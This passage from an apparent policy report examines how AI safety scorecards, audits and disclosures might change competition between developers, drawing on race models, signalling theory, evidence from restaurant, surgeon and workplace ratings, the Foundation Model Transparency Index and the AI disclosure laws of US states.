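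Another criticism is that scorecards reward paperwork. The Future of Life Institute suggests ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", including publishing a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. Answering its survey also counts as an indicator. Companies without a framework got some credit for signing general safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic. A company that hired two good policy writers could therefore score higher than one that spent the same money on engineers.

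The index has some protection against this. Its domain on current harms covers benchmark results and real incidents, and xAI got an F there despite having published a safety framework. Alibaba Cloud, which has no published framework, did better than Meta in that domain. Reviewers also marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it, even though its written whistleblower policy was reasonable. SaferAI has no such protection because it rates only documents, so its scores don't measure how safe a company is.

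The reviewers' freedom to weigh evidence as they like is harder to defend. In the governance domain, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in their favour that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Several companies had dropped earlier bans on military use, but reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic. A single reviewer can also change the result noticeably. If three reviewers grade a domain and one changes a C to an A, the domain score rises by 0.67 and the overall score by 0.11, which is far more than OpenAI lost between the two editions.

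The case for discretion is that a fixed formula would be easier for companies to game, and that experts can notice things no checklist anticipates. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue similarly about ESG ratings. They found that noisy ratings still contain useful information, and they oppose standardising them because that would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. The institute currently keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential. It could preserve their discretion and still show how much they disagree by publishing the range of grades for each domain, without naming anyone.

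## How visible differences could change competition

Scorecards, audits and compute disclosures can make AI safer only if somebody acts on them. Their supporters hope that customers and others will favour the developers with the best records, and that the other developers will then spend more on safety to win them back. This argument has four steps, and it fails if any of them is wrong.

### The argument link by link

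Visible differences in safety investment can change competition only if buyers, engineers, investors and insurers prefer safer developers. That preference is plausible for a hospital that would be responsible for a chatbot's bad advice, but less plausible for a student who wants help with an essay.

They also have to be able to tell developers apart. The White House safety pledge of September 2026 commits its signatories to an external auditor. But Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the pledge does not require them to publish the results. A hospital would learn only that every signatory has an auditor, which doesn't help it choose between them.

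The preference also has to be strong enough for the extra sales to cover the cost of the safety work. If a developer makes 25 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs $2 billion in extra sales a year to cover another $500 million a year of safety spending. If the safety work also delays a model, the developer needs still more sales to make up for what it loses by releasing late.

Finally, for competition to make a careless developer safer, the developer has to respond by investing more in safety. It could instead cut its prices and keep the customers who don't care much about safety. Hospitals and banks would then buy from the careful developer and everyone else from the cheaper one, which would be no safer than before.

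Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave an early version of the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They started from the idea in product safety economics that customers will pay less for a product they know is dangerous. They then asked why drug companies, which also gain by being first, don't keep cutting safety to beat each other. The explanation they found most plausible was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

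Askell and colleagues thought AI developers had the same incentives in a weaker form. Buyers struggle to judge a complex model, and waiting to learn from accidents is a bad idea if one might do irreversible harm. The incentives also depend on how valuable it is to be first. In some industries later entrants do better, because they can build on the pioneer's research and know more about the market. If AI is like that, developers have less reason to cut corners on safety.

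Anthropic has long called the hoped-for result a "race to the top", in which one developer adopts a good practice and its rivals feel pressure to copy it. In 2025 Anthropic pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had all adopted safety frameworks similar to its own. That is some evidence that rivals copied Anthropic, but not that customers influenced them. Dean and Larsen also suggest that verified compute disclosures might start a "race to the top" as the evidence of danger grows.

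### When a figure separates careful firms from careless ones

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence worked out when a demanding action can reveal something that outsiders cannot see. In his example, employers can't observe how able an applicant is, but a degree can reveal it if less able people find earning one too demanding to be worthwhile. This holds even if the course taught nothing useful.

For AI developers, the costly action could be reaching a safety level that an auditor confirms. Suppose a reputation for being careful is worth 10 to a developer, in extra sales and easier hiring. Reaching the audited level costs a careful developer 6 and a careless one 14. The careful developer would gain 4 and the careless one would lose 4, so only the careful one reaches that level, and customers can tell the two apart. This works when the reward exceeds the careful developer's cost but not the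 careless developer's.

Now suppose the careless firm can fake the figure for 3. It gains 7 by faking, so both firms have the figure and customers learn nothing from it. If half of all firms are careful, customers will treat a firm with the figure as average, which is worth 5. The careful firm then pays 6 to earn 5, so it would do better to stop.

| Situation | Careful firm's gain | Careless firm's gain | What happens |
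|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fake the figure | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 14 = −4 | Only the careful firm reaches the level |
| The careless firm can fake it for 3 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Both have the figure |
| Customers catch on | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | The careful firm gives up |
| Nobody can fake it and the reward is 15 | 15 − 6 = 9 | 15 − 14 = 1 | Both really reach the level |

The last row matters for the race to the top. At a reward of 10, customers can use the audited figure to identify the careless firm, but that firm is no safer. At 15, the careless firm invests as well, so customers can no longer use the figure to choose between the two, but both are now safer, which was the aim. An audited figure can therefore help buyers without making the industry safer, and making it safer takes a considerably larger reward.

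The costs also have to differ between the firms. If the only cost were the auditor's fee, both would pay it. A careful developer probably finds a high safety level cheaper to reach, because it already has the staff and records and its managers want some of the work done anyway. With more than two firms, the signal works only if none of them gains by imitating another. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) models this by treating every firm as choosing which other type to imitate.

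AI makes some signals easier to fake. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) presents a general model, not specific to AI developers, in which people can use AI to produce good-looking work more easily than an able person can by hand. Able and less able people may then send the same signal, so the receiver needs another one that is harder to produce with AI. A careless developer could likewise have its own model draft an impressive safety framework in an afternoon, but it would find a year of consistent chip records much harder to invent.

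Whether customers need an auditor depends partly on how much sellers gain from being believed. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) models an online market where sellers can grade themselves or pay for an outside certificate that bad sellers can't get. A bad seller who overstates its grade risks its reputation. Once being believed is valuable enough, that risk no longer deters all bad sellers, and self-grading stops separating good sellers from bad. Developers' own safety figures could likewise stop separating safer developers from less safe ones if large contracts came to depend on those figures.

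Insurance can weaken a signal too. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a customer $1 billion of damage, and a careless one has a 5 percent chance. A promise to pay compensation would cost the careful developer $10 million on average and the careless one $50 million. If the promise wins a contract worth $40 million in profit, only the careful developer will make it. But if an insurer covers both and charges each the average cost of $30 million, both will make the promise. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) finds this effect among companies that promise that a competent person can take over when their AI fails. The promise still distinguishes careful companies only if the insurer monitors its clients and charges the careless ones more.

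### *Racing to the Precipice*

Critics of openness can point to a race model in which more information makes disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team gets a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding disaster.

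A team receives 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 minus a number called enmity, which measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level alone. They did this under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

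| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When all capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead. If it is 0.2 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. With any more safety, a rival that took no precautions would overtake it. Public information is therefore most dangerous when the two best teams discover that they are close. A team that doesn't know its position in the race can't tell whether reducing safety would change the result, so it has less reason to reduce it.

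Frontier developers can no longer be completely ignorant of capabilities, because they test their own models thoroughly and can use each other's released ones. The realistic comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The difference in the chance of disaster is smaller in this comparison, and knowing everyone's capability can raise or lower it. In the third row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less than willingness to take risks, making capabilities public lowers the chance of disaster from 78 to 67 percent.

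### Capability and safety effort

The three versions of the model differ in how much the teams know about capability. No team in any version sees a rival's safety level before choosing its own. The result is therefore an argument against announcing how close a developer is to a breakthrough, but it does not directly apply to announcing how many people a developer employs on safety or what share of its chips they use.

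Disclosures about safety investment can also reveal information about capabilities. If a developer reports a safety share of 6 percent, rivals learn almost nothing about how good its next model will be. They learn more from a full breakdown in chip-hours, because they can see how much goes into capability research and may notice when a large training run begins. But readers need the totals to compare developers properly. One solution is to publish the shares and give the totals only to an auditor or regulator.

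Knowing that a rival is ahead gives a developer a reason to hurry, but having the rival's methods removes the lead. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

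### Later race models

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a similar race between two states, so the state with the lower score can still win. It finds that when information about capability is public, rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut back sharply on safety if they learn they are close.

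Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private once a lead of 0.1 in score gives more than about a 65 percent chance of winning. If luck matters more than that, making them public is safer. To apply this, AI developers would have to know how decisive a small lead is in their own race, and they probably disagree about it.

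Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of unverified claims with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The authors chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, not to test it, but this one suggests that exaggerated claims of progress can do more harm than accurate figures.

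*Racing to the Precipice* also gives each team only one choice, so no team can react to its rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the better of their two models is ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low enough, the companies race no matter how much they can see of each other's progress. If it is high enough, they can keep to the safe pace even when each hides its progress for a long time. Between those levels, whether they can keep to the safe pace depends on how quickly each would notice the other speeding up.

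With some of Fudenberg and Koh's example figures and a constant level of risk, a company that keeps to the safe pace alongside its rival earns 0.40 relative to its starting profit. A company that speeds up earns 0.34 if the rival notices at once and races too, but 0.42 if the rival never notices. Restraint therefore lasts only if each company would notice the other speeding up soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR.

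This seems to contradict the earlier result, since the information revealed here is about capability. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish a rival for speeding up, and the threat of punishment deters them from doing so. Frontier developers react to each other over months and years, so this is the more realistic assumption for now. It would become less realistic if AI progress became so fast that a few weeks' head start could decide the race.

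Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which players' choices depended on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. These patterns came from exploratory analyses, not ones planned in advance, and a short game is very different from decision-making at a company. Still, the patterns suggest that ranking companies by capability could make those at the bottom more reckless.

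### Harm to people who are not customers

Even perfectly informed customers will pay only for the safety they benefit from, and people who never chose the product may bear most of the harm from AI. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected damage, including $2 million to the developer's customers. The safeguard is worth its cost to society, but customers will pay at most $2 million for it. Publishing more accurate figures doesn't change this. It may even push developers towards the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as fewer false answers, and away from preventing attacks on strangers.

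This is probably the most serious weakness in the argument that customers will drive improvement. Lawsuits can partly correct it by making developers pay for harm to strangers, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has too little reason to worry about the largest disasters. Askell and colleagues point out that future generations can't sue.

Employees are a more promising group, because many of them care about people who will never use the product. A skilled researcher who refuses to join a careless developer does it real harm. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit, but they consider this a worst case and warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can make them so.

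### When a careful developer slows down

A developer that visibly puts safety first may also lose its lead to a less careful rival. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, suppose the leader has a capability of 1, its rival has 0.8, and enmity is 1. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins. If it publicly commits to a level of 0.5 instead, its score falls to 0.5, and the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.3. The chance of disaster falls from 80 to about 70 percent, but the leader would not make this commitment because its own chance of success would fall from 20 percent to zero.

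A slowdown may also change what the rival does with dangerous technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, if the states are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state refrains from using the unsafe technology unless it catches up. A leader that pauses makes it easier for the lagging state to catch up.

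Gan estimates how much one careful lab could reduce the risk of catastrophe by acting alone. In the starting scenario, three labs each put half of their compute into capability research, and the risk is 75 percent. If one lab cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If a common rule made all three labs cut to almost nothing, the risk would fall to 6 percent. The careful lab alone therefore achieves only 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would.

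In this example, the rivals slow down too, because a lab that is already likely to win gains less from extra speed. But their response depends on how much winning is worth. With three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if winning is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's business, and by speeding up if it is worth less. It is therefore reasonable to worry that slowing down will embolden rivals, but it doesn't always do so.

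Competition on safety shares could also speed up capability research. In Gan's model, when every lab doubles its safety share from 5 to 10 percent of compute, the labs respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50 to 59 percent. The risk falls only from 75 to 67.5 percent. The labs take all the extra compute from serving customers, which earns them nothing in the model, so real developers would probably speed up less. Even so, customers who reward a high safety share should also check whether capability research has grown.

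### Costs that fall on the careful

Disclosure can hurt a careful developer more than a careless one. A company that searches hard for misbehaviour by its models will find more of it, so its published record may look worse than a less thorough rival's. And if only careful developers explain how their systems work, careless ones gain useful knowledge from them without sharing any in return.

Such disadvantages can discourage careful developers from disclosing information, but better-designed measures can reduce them. An incident count is fairer if it comes with the amount of activity the developer monitored. For example, 20 incidents in a billion monitored actions is a better record than two in ten million. The imbalance between open and secretive developers is harder to remove while disclosure is voluntary, which is one reason some people want to make disclosure compulsory.

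### Rivals who would slow down together

Disclosure could also work without customers' involvement if developers want to be more careful but fear that their rivals won't be. In July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement saying that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, as Fudenberg and Koh note, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace.

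Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation between developers more likely:

- each is confident that the other will cooperate
- both gain a lot if both are careful
- a developer loses little if it is careful and its rival is not
- a developer gains little by exploiting a careful rival
- both lose a lot if neither is careful

Suppose each of two developers receives 10 if both are careful, 2 if only it is careful, 8 if only its rival is, and 5 if neither is. A developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to be careful too. If each puts that chance at 50 percent, both will be careless, though each would receive more if both were careful. If a verified disclosure raised both estimates to 70 percent, both would be careful.

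Trust alone is not enough if a developer gains more by exploiting a careful rival than by cooperating with it. If the 8 in the example were 12, the developer would do better by being careless however much it trusted its rival. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes. Disclosure can still help when the developers compete repeatedly, because a developer that speeds up can expect its rival to notice and respond, which reduces the gain from cheating.

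Even *Racing to the Precipice* allows for such a deal. Suppose the same two teams, with capabilities of 1 and 0.8, have a lower enmity of 0.5. If they race, the leader can expect 0.4 and its rival 0.2. If both take full precautions, the leader gets 1 and the rival 0.5. But the rival could secretly lower its safety level to just under 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8. The leader therefore needs to see the rival's safety effort in time to respond. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach by hindering trust.

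Other dangerous industries have managed something similar. Askell and colleagues cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants and share good practice. People generally consider the Institute more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent, possibly because the Institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

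Developers who want to slow down together have to know within weeks how much compute their rivals use for capability research. A safety share doesn't show how fast a rival is moving or whether it has sped up since the last report.

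## What happens when ratings are published

Economic models can show how published ratings might change competition, but not whether they do. Governments have published ratings of restaurants, hospitals and workplaces for decades, and economists have measured what followed.

### Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection grade on a card in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but nobody had posted the results where customers would see them.

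In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used inspection and sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to 90 percent over the period, but they attributed an increase of only about 5 percent to the hygiene grade cards. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5 percent more than those with a B.

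Some cities in the county did not at first require restaurants to display the card. Scores there rose nearly as much as where display was mandatory, which fits Grossman and Milgrom's argument that companies will disclose information voluntarily if customers can trust it. But the restaurants may have expected their cities to require it soon.

Scores could also have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness. They estimated that the cards had reduced these admissions by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. This finding made the cards a model for disclosure policy, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading.

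Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) refuted the hospital finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and that illness was already falling when the cards appeared. Admissions then fell by roughly 17 percent both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading. Using those other counties as the comparison, they estimated that the cards had about zero effect.

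In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding of a decline relative to the rest of the state, but accepted that the decline was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them, so the outbreak seems the better explanation.

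Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still reason to think customers responded to the grades. But the fall in illness was the main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner, and without it, the higher scores may partly reflect more lenient inspectors. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho had already studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for its grades to be reliable.

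### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon may notice that a patient is frailer than the records show. Declining to operate on such patients would improve the surgeon's rate.

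Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. Besides bypass patients, they studied everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, about 1.77 million people. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on do not affect who is in this second group.

After the report cards appeared, heart attack patients in the two states became more likely to have a bypass, but the extra operations all went to healthier patients. Among patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4 percent, and the rate of further heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5 percent. Hospital spending also rose.

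The report cards also did some good, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the cards harmed patients overall, at least in the short run. Among only the people who had bypass surgery, death rates appeared to improve, as earlier studies had reported. In one survey they cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients.

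An AI developer could do something similar by leaving its riskiest internal systems out of its incident count. Raters can make this harder by covering all of a developer's models, including unreleased ones.

### Naming workplaces that break safety rules

Publicity has worked better in workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about workplaces it had fined heavily for breaking safety rules. It generally did so only when the fine exceeded a cutoff, so the economist Matthew Johnson could compare what happened around workplaces with fines just above the cutoff and those with fines just below it, which were probably much alike in other ways. In a study published in 2020, Johnson found that after a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. One press release improved compliance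 as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

In other areas the effects were small. Ho and colleagues cite a study of nursing homes in which report cards led patients to choose better-rated homes, but the effect was "minimal". Jin and Leslie cite a study in which a free service that told parents about the quality and prices of local child care did not affect the quality of care.

### Conditions for success

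Simple and visible ratings seem to help. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. Adding an alert to the pages of the worst restaurants cut those intentions by a further 9 percent, even though the alert used the same threshold for a low score. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

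A single grade is less useful when users want different things. In Stanford GSB (2005), a business school article about the Los Angeles study, Leslie warned that the study's lessons might not apply to health insurance plans, because some people want the cheapest plan and others want the best care at any price. A single grade for an AI developer has the same problem, since a bank cannot tell from a C+ how well the developer guards against leaks of customer data.

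An independent inspector matters too. Los Angeles sent officials into restaurant kitchens, while most AI raters read what companies publish about themselves. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to an inspection, but METR does not issue grades that customers could use to compare developers.

People who see a rating also have to be able to act on it. A diner can walk to the restaurant next door, but a business that has built its software around one developer's models may need months to switch. It also has only a few frontier developers to choose from, and in the latest AI Safety Index none of them scored above a C+.

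### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides some of the best evidence on how AI companies respond to being rated, because its researchers have scored several of the same companies three times. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The index measures how much companies disclose about these models, not how safe the models are. Its founding paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), lists encouraging developers to share more information among its aims.

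Researchers from Stanford and other universities check whether a company discloses enough on each of 100 indicators and award one point for each. In the first edition, 32 indicators covered what goes into a model, such as data, human labour and compute. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 35 covered how people obtain and use it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how the editions differ:

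| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Indicators | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers, from public sources | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; researchers for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 | 95 |

For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to report on themselves instead of searching for public information. They contacted 19 developers, and 14 agreed. On average, these companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much compute and what hardware they had used to train their main models. Three of the smaller companies earned roughly half their points from new disclosures. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index,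 together with other interventions, improves transparency.

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that companies will often answer a specific question if someone asks it and publishes a score. But some of the 21-point rise must come from the new method, because a company can find its own information more easily than a researcher can. The two averages also cover different groups of companies.

Contact with the researchers also made a difference in 2025. Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional scores. Companies then clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points before publication. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their main model from theft, some of them because of the index. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their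 models, 11 had published nothing about doing so by the end of 2024.

The 2025 edition also gives companies a point for disclosing how they divide compute among the teams that work on building and releasing a model. IBM, DeepSeek and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned this point. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all nine compute indicators. Anthropic published the safety share of its research compute the following September, but the index does not seem to be the reason.

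### Why scores fell in 2025

The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, and press coverage in October 2026 still presented this as a decline in transparency, though Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised caution because the criteria had changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original indicators.

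Most of the drop in the average score comes from a change in which companies were scored. Wan and colleagues give enough figures to compare eight companies across both years, and the average for those eight fell only from about 53 to 47. The 2025 edition added four companies with low scores, including xAI and Midjourney with 14 points each, while several that took part in 2024 dropped out.

The average for those eight companies also hides large differences. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while the other six fell by an average of 15.5. Five large companies have appeared in all three editions:

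| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Harder questions explain part of these declines. In 2024 a company could earn a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have, so a company that repeated its old answer would lose the point. The researchers could measure this effect by scoring the companies' 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators.

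Participation also fell in 2025, when only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted prepared their own reports, half as many as the year before. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, partly because they could include information that was not yet public. Anthropic went from preparing its own report to only commenting on the researchers' version, which may explain some of the small drop in its score.

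Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named the company that supplied its compute in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing how much data and compute it used for training. For its Llama 4 model, Meta published neither a technical report nor a list of forbidden behaviour like the one for Llama 2. Wan and colleagues connect such changes to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Google told them that exact compute figures could help competitors work out its methods, and Anthropic described the information behind 27 indicators as proprietary. If a good score brings in little business, a company has little reason to publish information that might help a rival.

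### Whether anyone acts on AI ratings

Some indirect evidence suggests that customers influence developers' scores. Wan and colleagues found that developers selling mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those serving both businesses and consumers. They suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, and so wants to know more about it.

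The high scorers may also have had fewer trade secrets to protect. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, a tiny fraction of what frontier developers spend, so rivals were probably less interested in its methods. One developer declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that larger developers like these want to avoid very low scores but gain little from high ones.

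Laws and formal standards may have more influence than ratings do on the businesses that use AI. In a survey in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 60 percent of organisations said the EU's data protection law influenced their responsible AI practices; 36 percent named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems; and 33 percent named a US government framework for AI risk. The question was about regulation, so the answers don't show that ratings have no influence. But a customer can more easily require a supplier to meet a standard in a contract than to keep a letter grade that changes every few months.

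None of this evidence shows a customer changing supplier because of a safety rating, and the evidence on investors, insurers and job seekers is no more direct. The indexes record what companies do and disclose, but they don't track who buys from those companies or works for them. For now, the claim that the market rewards a good safety rating is based mainly on theory and on comparisons with other industries.

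AI companies do respond to the organizations that rate them. In late 2025, five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. But three published editions of the institute's AI Safety Index did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening earlier safety commitments, as WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported. The companies might have weakened them further without the index.

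### Other explanations for what companies did in 2026

The fourth AI Safety Index appeared in July 2026, and by the end of September both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that they were moving resources towards safety. The timing alone is not enough to credit the index. Both moves followed security incidents involving the companies' own models. Unlike a mediocre overall grade, these incidents explain why the companies chose security and monitoring.

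An incident can also lower a company's rating and change its behaviour. The Future of Life Institute gave lower scores for current harms in its Winter 2025 index, partly because of incidents involving ChatGPT, and reviewers urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users. If OpenAI then improved its safeguards, the low score might look like the cause, but the incidents, lawsuits and press coverage were also pushing OpenAI to improve them.

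Laws can also raise scores. The EU's AI Act has placed obligations on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. It requires them to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues matched their indicators to the official template for that summary. Scores on those indicators should rise in the next edition even if developers ignore the index. The 2025 scores probably came too early to show much of the law's effect. Companies that had signed the Act's voluntary code of practice scored 11 points higher than the rest, but the code came out halfway through the scoring, so more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

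Lawsuits can also make companies less open. Several developers face copyright claims over their training data, and Wan and colleagues note that these claims discourage them from disclosing what the data contains. Pressure from staff may also have caused the changes in 2026, since employees of four leading developers publicly called for a joint slowdown the same month the index came out.

### How to isolate the effect of a rating

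Comparing rated companies with unrated ones would not help much, because raters choose the most prominent developers, which also attract the most lawsuits and regulatory attention. There are also too few developers to repeat Johnson's comparison of cases just above and just below a cutoff.

A rater could instead score each company on 100 indicators, publish the results for a random half, chosen separately for each company, and keep the rest secret for a year. Suppose companies meet 40 percent of each set at the start, and a year later they meet 55 percent of the published indicators and 48 percent of the secret ones. New laws, incidents and other general causes should affect both sets about equally, so they would account for 8 points of the improvement on the published indicators, and publication for the other 7.

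The rater would also have to hide the secret scores from the companies, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index currently does not do. The result could still exaggerate the benefit of publication if companies neglected the secret indicators to improve the published ones, as surgeons improved their figures at the expense of sicker patients. It would also help to include some indicators that an outsider can check without relying on the company, such as how well a released model resists misuse.

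Customers' responses to ratings would be easier to test than developers' responses, because there are far more customers. A cloud company that sells access to several developers' models could show safety grades to a random half of its business customers and compare what the two halves buy over the next few months. Both halves would see the same prices and read the same news, so any large difference would come from the grades. A recruitment website could run the same test with engineers looking for jobs at AI companies.

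## Disclosure laws and proposals for a minimum safety share

Several governments now require large AI developers to publish how they manage the risks of their models. The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to disclose how much staff, money or computing power they devote to safety. The EU's rules mention such resources but set no amount.

### What the laws require

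The three American state laws share most of their wording. Their main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. All three address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Roughly every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the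 risks from using its models internally. These requirements do not depend on how many safety researchers the developer employs.

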